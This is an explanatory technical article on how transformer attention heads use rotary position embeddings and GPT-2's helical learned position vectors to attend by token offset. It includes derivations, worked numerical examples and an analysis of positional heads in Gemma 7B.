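# How attention heads use rotary position embeddings and helical position representations

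## How do attention heads get information about token order?

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, that carry information from one token (a word or word fragment) to another. The attention mechanism alone doesn't account for token order, so designers add a position signal. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates vectors inside each head by an angle proportional to the token's position. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, used an older method in which the model learned a separate vector for each position during training. Those vectors lie close to a helix, a curve that circles around an axis while advancing along it. Heads in both kinds of model can pick out tokens at particular distances, and researchers have worked out much of how they do it.

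### What a head computes

A transformer first turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to read, unless one of them deletes it. The feed-forward parts of a layer process each token's vector separately, so only the attention heads can move information between tokens.

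A head works with short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It multiplies the residual stream at each token by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the token that receives information. The keys and values belong to the tokens that might supply it. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ by a dot product, and the result is the score (many papers say "logit"):

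$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad q_i = W_Q x_i, \quad k_j = W_K x_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) included the division by $\sqrt{d}$ in the original transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, because they suspected that large dot products would otherwise slow training. Apart from that scaling, the score equals $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ act together as a single map, called the head's query-key map, from a pair of residual-stream vectors to a number.

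The softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{s_{i\ell}}}$$

The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. The sum in the denominator stops at $i$ because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This prevents a model trained to predict the next token from seeing that token in advance. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the mask by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

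The three-token text "dog bites dog" can serve as an example, with invented scores. At the first "dog", the mask leaves only that token, so it gets a weight of 1. At "bites", the head can attend to two tokens. If "dog" scores 0 and "bites" scores 1, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. At the second "dog", the head can attend to all three tokens, and scores of 1, 2 and 1 give weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21.

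The two "dog" keys score the same there, as they must in a model with no position signal (called NoPE, for "no positional encoding"). Both copies of "dog" enter the first layer as the same vector, so they have the same key and get equal scores from any query. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) use repeated tokens in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* to prove that a NoPE head cannot learn to put nearly all its weight on the previous token in every text. In a text that repeats a single token, all the keys are the same, so at the $n$-th token every weight, including the previous token's, is $1/n$.

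That theorem concerns a single head, but a whole NoPE model can predict text almost as well as one with learned position vectors. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained NoPE models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 13.10 on a large English corpus, against 13.05 for the same design with learned position vectors. They also trained small probe networks to guess a token's position from the residual stream. The guesses were no better than chance at the start, improved within four layers, and by the middle of the model were about as good as in the model with learned position vectors. Shuffling the tokens that preceded a prediction raised the NoPE model's average loss from about 4 to about 11, which shows that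 the model used their order.

Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the information comes from the causal mask, which lets a token at position $n$ attend to exactly $n$ tokens. A head that spreads its weight evenly would give a distinctive first token a weight of $1/n$, and later layers could estimate $n$ from that. The conjecture fits their control experiment, in which removing the position signal from models that fill in missing words and have no causal mask raised perplexity from about 4 to 147. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that a NoPE model can in principle recover absolute position in its first layer and relative position after that. Barbero and colleagues think the proof has limited practical use because it relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that suitable weights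 exist but not that training will find them. The position estimates in the probe results also became less precise further into the text, and an imprecise estimate is of little help to a head that must tell the last token from the one before it.

### Why heads need offsets

Some heads have to make that distinction. It depends on the offset, which is the query token's position minus the key token's position, so the previous token has offset 1. A positional head's scores depend on the keys' positions, not their content. The most common example is the previous-token head, which attends mainly to offset 1.

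A well-known mechanism for continuing repeated text depends on copying information from each token to the next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which a good guess is "sat". Two heads in different layers produce this guess. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and writes information about that earlier token into the residual stream, so the vector at "sat" now includes the information that "cat" came before. In the later layer, an induction head builds its keys from this information. The query at the second "cat" matches the key at "sat", so the head attends there, and its output raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

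The mechanism works even on meaningless text. Elhage and colleagues fed a small model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and its induction heads still attended to the right places. The content of random tokens doesn't reveal their order, so the record of the preceding token has to come from a head that attends by position. In the two-layer model they analyzed, that head attended mostly to the previous token and somewhat to the current token and the token two positions back.

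Olsson and colleagues propose that induction accounts for most in-context learning, by which they mean the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text gets longer. They have strong causal evidence for small attention-only models. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational, so induction's contribution is less certain. Either way, keeping track of offset 1 is useful to a language model, and in induction the precision of an early head limits what a later head can do.

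### Position in the residual stream or inside the head

The original transformer added a fixed vector for each position $m$ to the token's vector at the input. This vector consisted of pairs $\sin(\omega m)$ and $\cos(\omega m)$, with a different frequency $\omega$ for each pair. The fastest pair completes a cycle in about 6 tokens and the slowest in slightly under 63,000. Vaswani and colleagues chose these functions because moving by a fixed number of tokens changes the vector by a fixed linear map, which they hypothesized would make it easy for a model to learn to attend by relative position. They also tried learned vectors, which gave nearly identical results, but kept the sinusoids because they hoped these would extend to texts longer than those in training.

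Both later methods derive from this one. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each token embedding at the input, but every coordinate of that vector is learned during training instead of computed from a formula. RoPE still uses sines and cosines, but it doesn't add a position vector to the embeddings.

Addition has consequences that show up as soon as one expands the score. Write $t_i$ for the token's own vector, $p_i$ for its position vector and $M$ for the query-key map. In the first layer, leaving aside scaling and the normalization that models apply before each head, the score is

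$$(t_i + p_i)^\top M (t_j + p_j) = t_i^\top M t_j + t_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M t_j + p_i^\top M p_j$$

The first term compares contents, the last compares positions, and the two in the middle mix them. In a positional head, the last term has to account for most of the difference in scores between keys. The architecture doesn't force that term to be a function of the offset $i - j$. The term could just as well be largest at position 7 for every query, so the model has to learn any dependence on the offset during training.

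The position vector also remains in the residual stream, where any later component can read it. Value vectors contain a projection of it, so a head can copy a position from one token to another. Elhage and colleagues compare position embeddings to addresses and point out that they allow a second way to do induction, using what they call pointer arithmetic. One head could find the earlier "cat" and copy its position to the current token, and a later head could then attend to the position after it.

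*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced RoPE, which acts inside each attention head. It divides the query and the key into pairs of coordinates, each defining a rotary plane, and rotates each pair by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed frequency. Position then affects the dot product of the query and key only through the difference between their angles, which depends on the offset between the two tokens. The rotation does not change the length of either vector (*Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding*, 2026). In the equations in *Translution* (2025), the input has no position vector, and the queries and keys are rotated but the values are not. RoPE therefore affects which tokens a head attends to, but does not rotate the information the head copies from them.

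RoPE gives every head in every layer an exact position signal, but does not itself write position information into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that this rules out pointer arithmetic on position embeddings, because there are none to copy. The residual stream can still contain position information, because RoPE models also have a causal mask, and the NoPE experiments show that a model can build a rough record of position from the mask alone.

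ALiBi, an alternative to RoPE and learned vectors, subtracts from each score a penalty that grows with distance. It had the lowest perplexity of the four schemes that Haviv and colleagues compared. But RoPE became the widely used method. Barbero and colleagues name Llama 3 and Gemma among the models that use it, and *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of transformers for language, images and three-dimensional data.

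### Rotations and curves

A rotation of the plane by an angle $\varphi$ multiplies a vector of two coordinates by the matrix

$$R(\varphi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{pmatrix}$$

A quarter turn, for example, takes $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. Rotations preserve length, and applying two in succession adds their angles, so $R(a)R(b) = R(a+b)$. The transpose of a rotation matrix turns the vector back by the same angle.

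The sinusoidal embeddings already contain such rotations. Put the cosine first, and the pair for position $m$ is the point $(\cos\omega m, \sin\omega m)$ on a circle. One step forward in the text multiplies it by $R(\omega)$, which is the fixed linear map that Vaswani and colleagues had in mind. Elhage and colleagues draw the consequence for heads: a query-key map that itself contains a rotation can favour any offset. For a single pair, the map $R(\omega r)$ gives the score

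$$p_i^\top R(\omega r)\, p_j = \cos\big(\omega(i - j - r)\big)$$

which is greatest at offset $r$ (and again one full cycle further on, a repetition that pairs with other frequencies can break). The argument assumes that the embeddings are sinusoidal, either by design or because training made them so. For GPT-2 that is a question of fact about 1,024 learned vectors.

Those vectors have 768 coordinates each in the smallest GPT-2, too many to plot directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting GPT-2's position vectors along the first three of these directions shows a helix. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. In this field, a manifold is a smooth curve or surface of activation vectors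 along which some quantity varies. A manifold can be curved, so it may need a subspace with more dimensions than its own to contain it. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional manifold that needs a two-dimensional subspace.

PCA ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, not by how much the heads use them. If a head's query-key map sends a direction to zero, variation along that direction doesn't affect the head's attention scores. Evidence about how heads use position has to come from their weights and from how their attention changes when an experimenter alters the position signal.

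In a RoPE model, the designers fix the frequencies before training, and each head can learn only queries and keys that work with them. In GPT-2, training shaped the helical curve and the heads that read it at the same time, and could have produced another way of telling tokens apart. Does a head compute differently when the architecture supplies a rotation than when training produces a curve?

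## How do rotary embeddings make a score depend on distance?

RoPE rotates each vector according to its absolute position, but the score depends on position only through the offset between the two vectors, because rotating both by the same amount leaves the angle between them unchanged.

### From positions to offsets

Su and colleagues looked for an encoding that would make the dot product of a query and a key depend on position only through the offset between their tokens. The encoding had to change the query using only the query token's position and the key using only the key token's position.

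Su and colleagues first solved the problem for queries and keys with two coordinates. Such a vector has a length and an angle, so the requirement that scores depend on position only through the offset splits into a condition on each. A query and a key from the same position always have offset 0, so the product of their lengths must be the same at every position. They chose the simplest solution, in which position doesn't change lengths. Each step forward in the text must also add the same amount to the angle, or else the same two neighbouring tokens would score differently early and late in a text. Position therefore adds an angle equal to the position times a constant $\omega$, the rotary frequency. The requirement doesn't determine the value of $\omega$.

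Larger heads repeat this in many planes. Write $q_i^{(n)}$ and $k_j^{(n)}$ for the query's and the key's coordinates in plane $n$. RoPE rotates the first by $\omega_n i$ and the second by $\omega_n j$. With $r = i - j$ for the offset, the plane contributes

$$\big(R(\omega_n i)\,q_i^{(n)}\big)^\top R(\omega_n j)\,k_j^{(n)} = q_i^{(n)\top} R(-\omega_n i)\,R(\omega_n j)\,k_j^{(n)} = q_i^{(n)\top} R(-\omega_n r)\,k_j^{(n)}$$

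Transposing the first rotation reverses it, so the two angles add up to one that depends only on the difference between the positions. A given query and key therefore get the same score at positions 12 and 10 as at positions 1,012 and 1,010.

The cancellation applies only to the rotations, so the vectors they act on can still carry the rough record of position that a model builds from the causal mask. *A Circular Argument* (van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as a reason to doubt that RoPE models depend only on relative position.

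RoPE also adds little computation. The model rotates each key once, by the key's own position, and can store the result for all later queries. EleutherAI's explainer *Rotary Embeddings* puts the added running time at 1 to 3 percent. One of its two implementations pairs each coordinate with its neighbour, and the other pairs it with the coordinate half a vector further on. A model can learn with either pairing, but a researcher who wants to identify the rotation planes from a trained model's weights has to know which one it uses.

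### The score as a sum of waves

A second way of writing the score makes the dependence on distance easier to see. In plane $n$, let $\alpha_n$ be the query's angle before rotation and $\beta_n$ the key's. RoPE changes them to $\alpha_n + \omega_n i$ and $\beta_n + \omega_n j$, which differ by $\omega_n r + \alpha_n - \beta_n$. A dot product in a plane is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so

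$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{n=0}^{d/2-1} \big|q_i^{(n)}\big|\,\big|k_j^{(n)}\big| \cos(\omega_n r + \phi_n), \qquad \phi_n = \alpha_n - \beta_n$$

For a given query and key, each plane adds a cosine wave in the offset to the score. The lengths of the query and key in that plane set the wave's height, and the phase $\phi_n$ sets where its peaks fall. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) gives the same sum in complex numbers. Each plane's term is a coefficient that contains the query and key's whole contribution, multiplied by a rotation that depends only on frequency and offset.

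The lengths and phases depend on the learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but the designers choose the frequencies before training. A plane contributes little to the score if the head's queries or keys are short there. Its contribution is largest at offset $r_0$ if the key's angle is $\omega_n r_0$ ahead of the query's. A head is positional if its lengths and phases are nearly the same for all tokens; otherwise its scores also depend on content.

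### Frequencies and periods

Su and colleagues took their frequencies from the sinusoidal embeddings of the original transformer:

$$\omega_n = b^{-2n/d}, \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, d/2 - 1$$

The base $b$ was 10,000. Barbero and colleagues note that later models, including Llama 3, use 500,000. Plane 0 turns by 1 radian per token with either base. A plane's period, the number of tokens in which it completes a full turn, is $2\pi/\omega_n$. A head with 128 coordinates has 64 planes, with these periods in tokens:

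| Plane | Period at base 10,000 | Period at base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 63 | 167 |
| 32 | 628 | 4,443 |
| 48 | 6,283 | about 118,000 |
| 63 (slowest) | about 54,000 | about 2.6 million |

Each plane rotates about 13 percent more slowly than the one before it at base 10,000, and about 19 percent more slowly at base 500,000. A larger base therefore slows every plane except the first and slows the last ones most.

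Many planes never complete a turn during training. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a review, puts the boundary at the first plane whose period is at least as long as the training texts. For texts of 8,192 tokens and base 10,000, that is plane 50. Training covers at least one full cycle of the 50 faster planes but only part of a cycle of the other 14, so a longer text produces angles that did not occur in training. Llama 3 handles texts of about 128,000 tokens. Over that distance, the slowest plane would make more than two turns at base 10,000 but only about a twentieth of a turn at base 500,000.

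### A score worked by hand

A head with four coordinates and base 10,000 has two planes, a fast one with frequency 1 and a slow one with frequency 0.01. Suppose the query token is at position 12, and its query is $(1, 0)$ in the fast plane and $(2, 0)$ in the slow plane. The key token is at position 10, and its key is $(0, 1)$ in the fast plane and $(1, 0)$ in the slow plane.

In the fast plane, the query turns by 12 radians to $(0.844, -0.537)$ and the key by 10 radians to $(0.544, -0.839)$. Their dot product is $0.459 + 0.450 = 0.909$. In the slow plane, the query turns by 0.12 radians to $(1.986, 0.239)$ and the key by 0.10 radians to $(0.995, 0.100)$, and their dot product is $1.976 + 0.024 = 2.000$. The two dot products add up to 2.909, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives a score of 1.45.

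The cosine form reaches the same result without using the positions. The key starts a quarter turn ahead of the query in the fast plane, so the phase is $-\pi/2$ and the contribution is $\cos(2 - \pi/2) = 0.909$. In the slow plane the phase is 0, and the contribution is $2\cos(0.02) = 2.000$. Other offsets need only a new value of $r$:

| Offset | Fast plane | Slow plane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
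| 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 5 | −0.96 | 2.00 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.49 |
| 100 | −0.51 | 1.08 | 0.29 |
| 314 | −0.16 | −2.00 | −1.08 |
| 628 | −0.31 | 2.00 | 0.84 |

The fast plane separates offset 2 from offset 5, but its wave repeats every 6.3 tokens, so offset 8 falls closer to a peak than offset 2 does. The slow plane barely changes over the first ten tokens. By offset 314 it has made half a turn, so a query and key that were aligned in this plane at offset 0 point in opposite directions. At offset 628 they align again.

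### Why rotations?

Su and colleagues found one encoding that met their requirement. A machine-learning researcher at the trading firm Jane Street later worked out, in a blog post, what other encodings would do so. Suppose that position acts on queries and keys linearly, through matrices $F(i)$ and $G(j)$, so that the dot product becomes $q_i^\top F(i)^\top G(j)\, k_j$. The researcher concedes that linearity is a convenience without a rigorous justification. Suppose also that $F(i)^\top G(j)$ depends only on the offset, and call it $A(i - j)$. The weights can absorb any fixed matrix, so $A(0)$ can be the identity without loss of generality. Then $F(j)^\top$ and $G(j)$ are inverses of each other, and for any three positions

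$$A(i-j)\,A(j-l) = F(i)^\top G(j)\,F(j)^\top G(l) = F(i)^\top G(l) = A(i-l)$$

Carrying a key across one gap and then another has the same effect as carrying it across the combined gap. If $A$ also varies continuously, it is what mathematicians call a one-parameter group, and every such group of matrices has the form

$$A(r) = \exp(rB) = I + rB + \tfrac{1}{2}(rB)^2 + \cdots$$

for some fixed matrix $B$, the generator. The choice of a position encoding thus comes down to the choice of $B$, and there are only a few kinds:

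| Generator | Effect at offset $r$ | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | NoPE |
| Positive real eigenvalue | Exponential growth | Nowhere, since distant keys would dominate |
| Negative real eigenvalue | Exponential decay | Many linear-attention models |
| Pair of imaginary eigenvalues | Rotation | RoPE |
| Complex pair with negative real part | Rotation with decay | RetNet and Mamba-3 |
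| Too few eigenvectors ("defective") | Terms that are polynomial in $r$ | ALiBi, using extra coordinates |

For the last row, the simplest defective generator gives $A(r) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & r \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$. Appending two coordinates to each vector, $(-c, 0)$ in the query and $(0, 1)$ in the key, adds a term $-cr$ to the dot product, which is ALiBi's distance penalty. The Jane Street researcher expected no practical use for this class until a reader brought up ALiBi. *Group Representational Position Encoding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had independently placed RoPE and ALiBi in one framework of this kind. *PJ-RoPE* (2026) goes further by multiplying rotations by powers of the offset.

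Singling out rotations therefore takes one more condition besides linearity, dependence on the offset and continuity. In *Learning the RoPEs*, Schenck, Reid and colleagues (2025) require the same matrix $R(i)$ to act on queries and keys, with $R(i)^\top R(j) = R(j - i)$. Setting $i = j$ gives $R(i)^\top R(i) = I$, so the matrix preserves the length of every vector. This rules out growth, decay and the defective case, and leaves a generator whose transpose is its negative (a skew-symmetric matrix). Such a generator produces only rotations in mutually perpendicular planes, each at its own speed. Su and colleagues excluded the same cases when they chose to have position leave lengths unchanged. They could instead have multiplied queries by $e^{-\gamma i}$, shrinking them, and keys by $e^{\gamma j}$, enlarging them. This would still have met their requirement, and scores would have had a factor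 of $e^{-\gamma r}$.

van de Geijn and colleagues assume a skew-symmetric generator from the beginning. They prove that for text, where position is a single number, any such encoding is equivalent to RoPE with learned frequencies. The planes of a general rotation needn't line up with pairs of coordinates, but $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can absorb the change of axes. A rotation that mixes all 128 coordinates therefore can't produce any scores that are out of reach for RoPE with suitable frequencies. It may still be easier to train. Schenck and colleagues got better results in vision and robotics by learning the change of axes explicitly, to their own surprise. None of these arguments determines the frequencies, so the geometric series remains a separate design choice.

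The derivations also assume that scores should depend only on the offset. Van de Geijn and colleagues call the usual defence of this assumption circular, because people credit RoPE's success to its being relative and then require new encodings to be relative because RoPE succeeded. They tested the assumption on images, where position has two coordinates, using rotations that don't commute. Scores then depended on more than the offset, yet the models learned at least as well as those with ordinary RoPE. The test has no direct counterpart in text, where all the rotations commute.

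EleutherAI's results for text are similar. In models with about 125 million parameters, learned position vectors reached a perplexity of 16.59, RoPE 15.78, and the scheme from the T5 model 16.46. T5's scheme is also relative, since it adds a learned number to the score for each offset, but it achieved only a small part of RoPE's improvement. The three schemes ranked in the same order in models ten times larger. Two comparisons aren't conclusive, but they suggest that dependence on the offset accounts for less of RoPE's advantage than the derivations might suggest. For a given offset, T5 adds the same number whatever the tokens contain, whereas the effect of an offset in RoPE varies with the query and the key.

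### Does attention fade with distance?

Su and colleagues listed a further advantage, which they called long-term decay. They said that the dot product shrinks as the offset grows, and that this suits language because distant tokens usually have less to do with each other. Their proof bounds the size of the score. Let $h_n$ be the complex coefficient that the query and key give to plane $n$ (with $h_{d/2} = 0$), and let $S_n$ be the sum of the first $n$ rotations $e^{i\omega_0 r}, e^{i\omega_1 r}, \dots$, where $i$ is now the imaginary unit. Rearranging the sum gives

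$$\Big|\sum_{n=0}^{d/2-1} h_n e^{i\omega_n r}\Big| \;\le\; \max_n |h_{n+1} - h_n| \,\sum_{n=1}^{d/2} |S_n|$$

At offset 0 all the rotations point the same way and $|S_n| = n$. At larger offsets the rotations in the fast planes point in different directions and partly cancel, so the right-hand side tends to fall. The inequality holds for every query and key, but it gives only a loose upper limit on the size of the score. If each of 64 planes contributes exactly 1 at offset 0, the sum is 64 and the bound is 2,080, which leaves room for the score to rise substantially even while the bound falls.

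*Position Encoding in Transformers* correctly explains that each plane's contribution oscillates with distance, so for a fixed query and key, a more distant token isn't guaranteed to score lower. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, still overstates the result by describing the bound as strictly forcing attention to decay.

Scores fade with distance when the query and key point the same way in every plane. All the phases are then 0, so the score is a sum of terms proportional to $\cos(\omega_n r)$. In a 64-plane head with base 10,000, 48 planes have turned by at most one radian at offset 10, 32 at offset 100, and 16 at offset 1,000. The planes that have turned further contribute cosines of both signs, which largely cancel, so each tenfold increase in distance lowers the score by a similar amount. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion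 in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) derives this roughly logarithmic decline for scores averaged over many pairs, assuming that queries and keys agree about equally in all planes.

Barbero and colleagues object that this case is unrealistic. As they read it, the decay argument asks what happens to vectors that already match, and ignores those that don't, whose dot product can increase with distance. They prove two propositions against the general claim. The first is that for any query other than zero and any offset $r_0$, some key scores highest at exactly that offset. The proof takes the query itself and turns it forward by $\omega_n r_0$ in each plane to make the key. Before scaling, the score is then

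$$\sum_n \big|q^{(n)}\big|^2 \cos\big(\omega_n (r - r_0)\big)$$

The cosines all equal 1 at $r = r_0$ and at no other offset, because no plane completes a whole number of turns in a whole number of tokens. But the score at another offset can come very close to the maximum. The fastest plane makes almost exactly seven turns in 44 tokens, so if a head used only this plane to attend to the previous token, its score at offset 45 would be within 0.02 percent of its score at offset 1. The head would need other planes to tell the two offsets apart.

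Barbero and colleagues' second proposition is that the expected score is zero at every offset when queries and keys are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. This is because rotating a Gaussian vector produces another with the same distribution. For the same reason, the whole distribution of scores is identical at every offset, so large scores are as common between distant tokens as between neighbours. When they plotted the scores, they saw decay with distance if every coordinate of the query and key was 1, but no clear decay for random vectors, even when they repeated a single random query and a single random key at all positions.

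According to *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026), queries and keys in trained models gather in two clouds on opposite sides of the origin, so their average dot product is negative, and neither independent random vectors nor perfectly matched ones describe them well. If a query and key are exactly opposed in a plane, the phase is $\pi$ and the plane contributes $-|q||k|\cos(\omega_n r)$. This contribution is lowest at offset 0 and rises over the first half turn, so distance initially raises the score for such pairs. The paper attributes failures on very long texts to this effect, because ordinary keys come to outscore the first token's key, which normally receives much of the attention. Shen, Yin and colleagues, in *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, likewise suggest that decay breaks down beyond the training length because so many queries and keys form obtuse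 angles.

A narrower form of the decay claim holds despite these objections. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) compares keys that resemble the query with random keys and finds that the extra attention a head can give to the similar keys declines with distance. The cosine form explains why. If a key equals the query plus independent noise, the noise averages out, and the expected score is that of a perfectly matched pair. A random key's expected score is zero at every distance, as in the second proposition. When all planes have equal weight, the gap between the two expected scores is therefore proportional to $\sum_n \cos(\omega_n r)$, and *CoPE* (2026) points out that this sum must stay above zero for similar tokens to keep any advantage.

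This assumes that the head weights all planes equally, but training can change those weights. Once the fast planes have averaged out, the remaining score depends on the slow ones. If a head stores a match entirely in its slowest plane, then at a distance of 10,000 tokens it keeps about 40 percent of the original score with base 10,000 and more than 99.9 percent with base 500,000.

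## How can a head attend to a fixed distance using fast rotations?

For any query and any chosen offset, there is a key that scores highest at that offset. A previous-token head must also favour offset 1 for every query, whatever the tokens are, and by a large enough margin that the softmax gives the previous token's key nearly all the weight. Barbero and colleagues prove that a single RoPE head can do this and that a single NoPE head cannot.

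They say a head can learn the pattern if, for texts up to some fixed length and for any small number $\epsilon$, suitable queries and keys give the previous token a weight above $1 - \epsilon$. Their theorem also covers diagonal heads, which attend to the current token (offset 0). These heads are called diagonal because offset 0 runs down the main diagonal when the weights are drawn as a grid with a row for each query and a column for each key.

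### Turning the keys by one step

In this construction, every token has the same query $\psi$ and the same key, regardless of content. The key is $\psi$ turned forward in each plane by RoPE's per-token angle, so $k^{(n)} = R(\omega_n)\psi^{(n)}$. This is the matched key described earlier, with $r_0 = 1$. The phase in plane $n$ is $-\omega_n$, so the waves from all the planes peak together at offset 1. A diagonal head needs no turn, because its queries and keys are equal.

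The softmax turns this peak into nearly all of the weight if $\psi$ is long enough. Take a head with one plane of frequency $\omega$, and let $A = |\psi|^2/\sqrt d$ be its score at offset 1, so that its score at offset $r$ is $A\cos(\omega(r-1))$. The previous token's weight is

$$\alpha_{i,i-1} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \neq 1} e^{-A\,[1 - \cos(\omega (r-1))]}}$$

where the sum runs over the other offsets in the text. Apart from offset 1, no offset aligns the query and key perfectly, so every bracket is positive and every term shrinks towards zero as $A$ grows.

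At the tenth token of a text, with $\omega = 1$, the previous token gets a weight of 0.19 if $A = 1$, 0.56 if $A = 10$ and 0.98 if $A = 100$. Raising $A$ from 1 to 100 takes a vector ten times as long. The token at offset 7 gets the second-highest weight, 0.38 when $A = 10$, because it lies six tokens beyond the target and 6 radians is almost a full turn.

### Why a NoPE head can't do it alone

A single NoPE head can't act as a previous-token or diagonal head because it gives repeated tokens equal weights. A sequence made of a start marker and two copies of the same word is enough to prove this. At the third token, each copy gets less than half the weight, but a previous-token head must focus on the first copy and a diagonal head must focus on the second.

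The argument requires the two copies to enter the head as identical vectors, which is guaranteed only in the first layer. If a first-layer head spreads its weight evenly, it gives the marker less weight at the second copy than at the first. The copies then leave the layer with different vectors, and a head in a later layer can tell them apart. Barbero and colleagues therefore limit their claim to a head in isolation.

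This workaround depends on the start marker. Without it, in a text that repeats a single token, every head averages identical value vectors, so all positions stay identical however many layers the model has. But most texts contain different tokens, and a stack of NoPE layers can use those differences to tell positions apart. RoPE's advantage is that a single head can attend to a fixed distance without relying on earlier layers. Gemma 7B, the Google model that Barbero and colleagues studied most closely, has positional heads in its first layer.

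### Why one fast plane isn't enough

The theorem holds even for a head with a single plane, but such a head would work badly on long texts. The fastest plane nearly repeats after 44 tokens ($\cos 44 \approx 0.9998$), so the tokens at offsets 1 and 45 get nearly equal weights even at $A = 100$. To give the previous token (offset 1) 99 times the weight of the token at offset 45, the head would need $A$ to be about 29,000.

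A second plane solves the problem without needing a large peak contribution. In a head with 256 coordinates and base 10,000, as in Gemma 7B, the next plane turns by about 0.931 radians per token. Between offsets 1 and 45 it makes about six and a half turns, so its contribution at offset 45 is close to its minimum, at $-0.995$ times its peak. If both planes have the same peak $A$, their contributions add up to $2A$ at offset 1 and almost cancel at offset 45. An $A$ of about 2.3 is now enough for the same 99-to-1 preference.

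Doubling the distance brings back the trouble. After 88 tokens, the first plane has made almost exactly 14 turns and the second slightly more than 13, so the key at offset 89 reaches 99 percent of the peak score. More planes are needed to suppress that match. The table gives scores as fractions of the score at offset 1 when a head uses the fastest one, two, four or eight planes equally:

| Planes | Offset 2 | Offset 7 | Offset 8 | Offset 45 | Offset 89 |
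|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The added planes are slower, so their scores differ less between neighbouring tokens. The score at offset 2 rises from 54 to 70 percent of the peak, and the score at offset 0 is the same by symmetry. If each new plane adds to the peak, the absolute gap between offsets 1 and 2 still grows, but if the head has to divide a fixed total among its planes, the gap shrinks. A previous-token head therefore needs several planes, and the fast ones do most to separate the target from its neighbours.

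No finite number of planes removes all false matches. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang et al., 2026) proves that if all queries are the same and all keys are the same, infinitely many offsets score within any chosen tolerance of the maximum, whatever the frequencies. This follows from a counting argument. If we divide each plane's circle into small arcs, there are only finitely many combinations of arcs, so in a long enough text two offsets must fall into the same combination. Moving by the distance between those two offsets rotates every plane by almost a whole number of turns, so an offset that far beyond the target scores almost as high as the target.

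Each extra plane multiplies the number of combinations, which tends to push the false matches further away. The result is compatible with Barbero and colleagues' theorem, which fixes the maximum text length first and then allows vectors as long as that length requires.

Trained models do show false matches. Du and colleagues averaged the attention of a previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each. Most of the attention near the diagonal was at offset 1, but a considerable share went to other fixed offsets, which appear in the attention grid as faint lines parallel to the main diagonal. The lines disappeared when the researchers dropped each plane's contribution beyond its first full turn, which is good evidence that the repeating rotations caused them.

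### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues compared the construction with three heads in Gemma 7B, all of which rely mainly on fast planes. Head 5 in layer 1 and head 8 in layer 27 are diagonal heads, and head 8 in layer 1 is a previous-token head. The test uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product can't exceed the product of the vectors' lengths. A score reaches this bound only if the query and key point the same way after rotation, as they do at the target offset in the construction.

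The ranges below cover most of the short list of tokens for which Barbero and colleagues give scores:

| Head | Target offset | Score at target | Share of upper bound | Score at the competing offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 5 | 0 | 91 to 383 | 70–81% | 29 to 82 (offset 1) |
| Layer 27, head 8 | 0 | 46 to 105 | 80–91% | −10 to 33 (offset 1) |
| Layer 1, head 8 | 1 | 14 to 35 | 18–45% | −1 to 5 (offset 0) |

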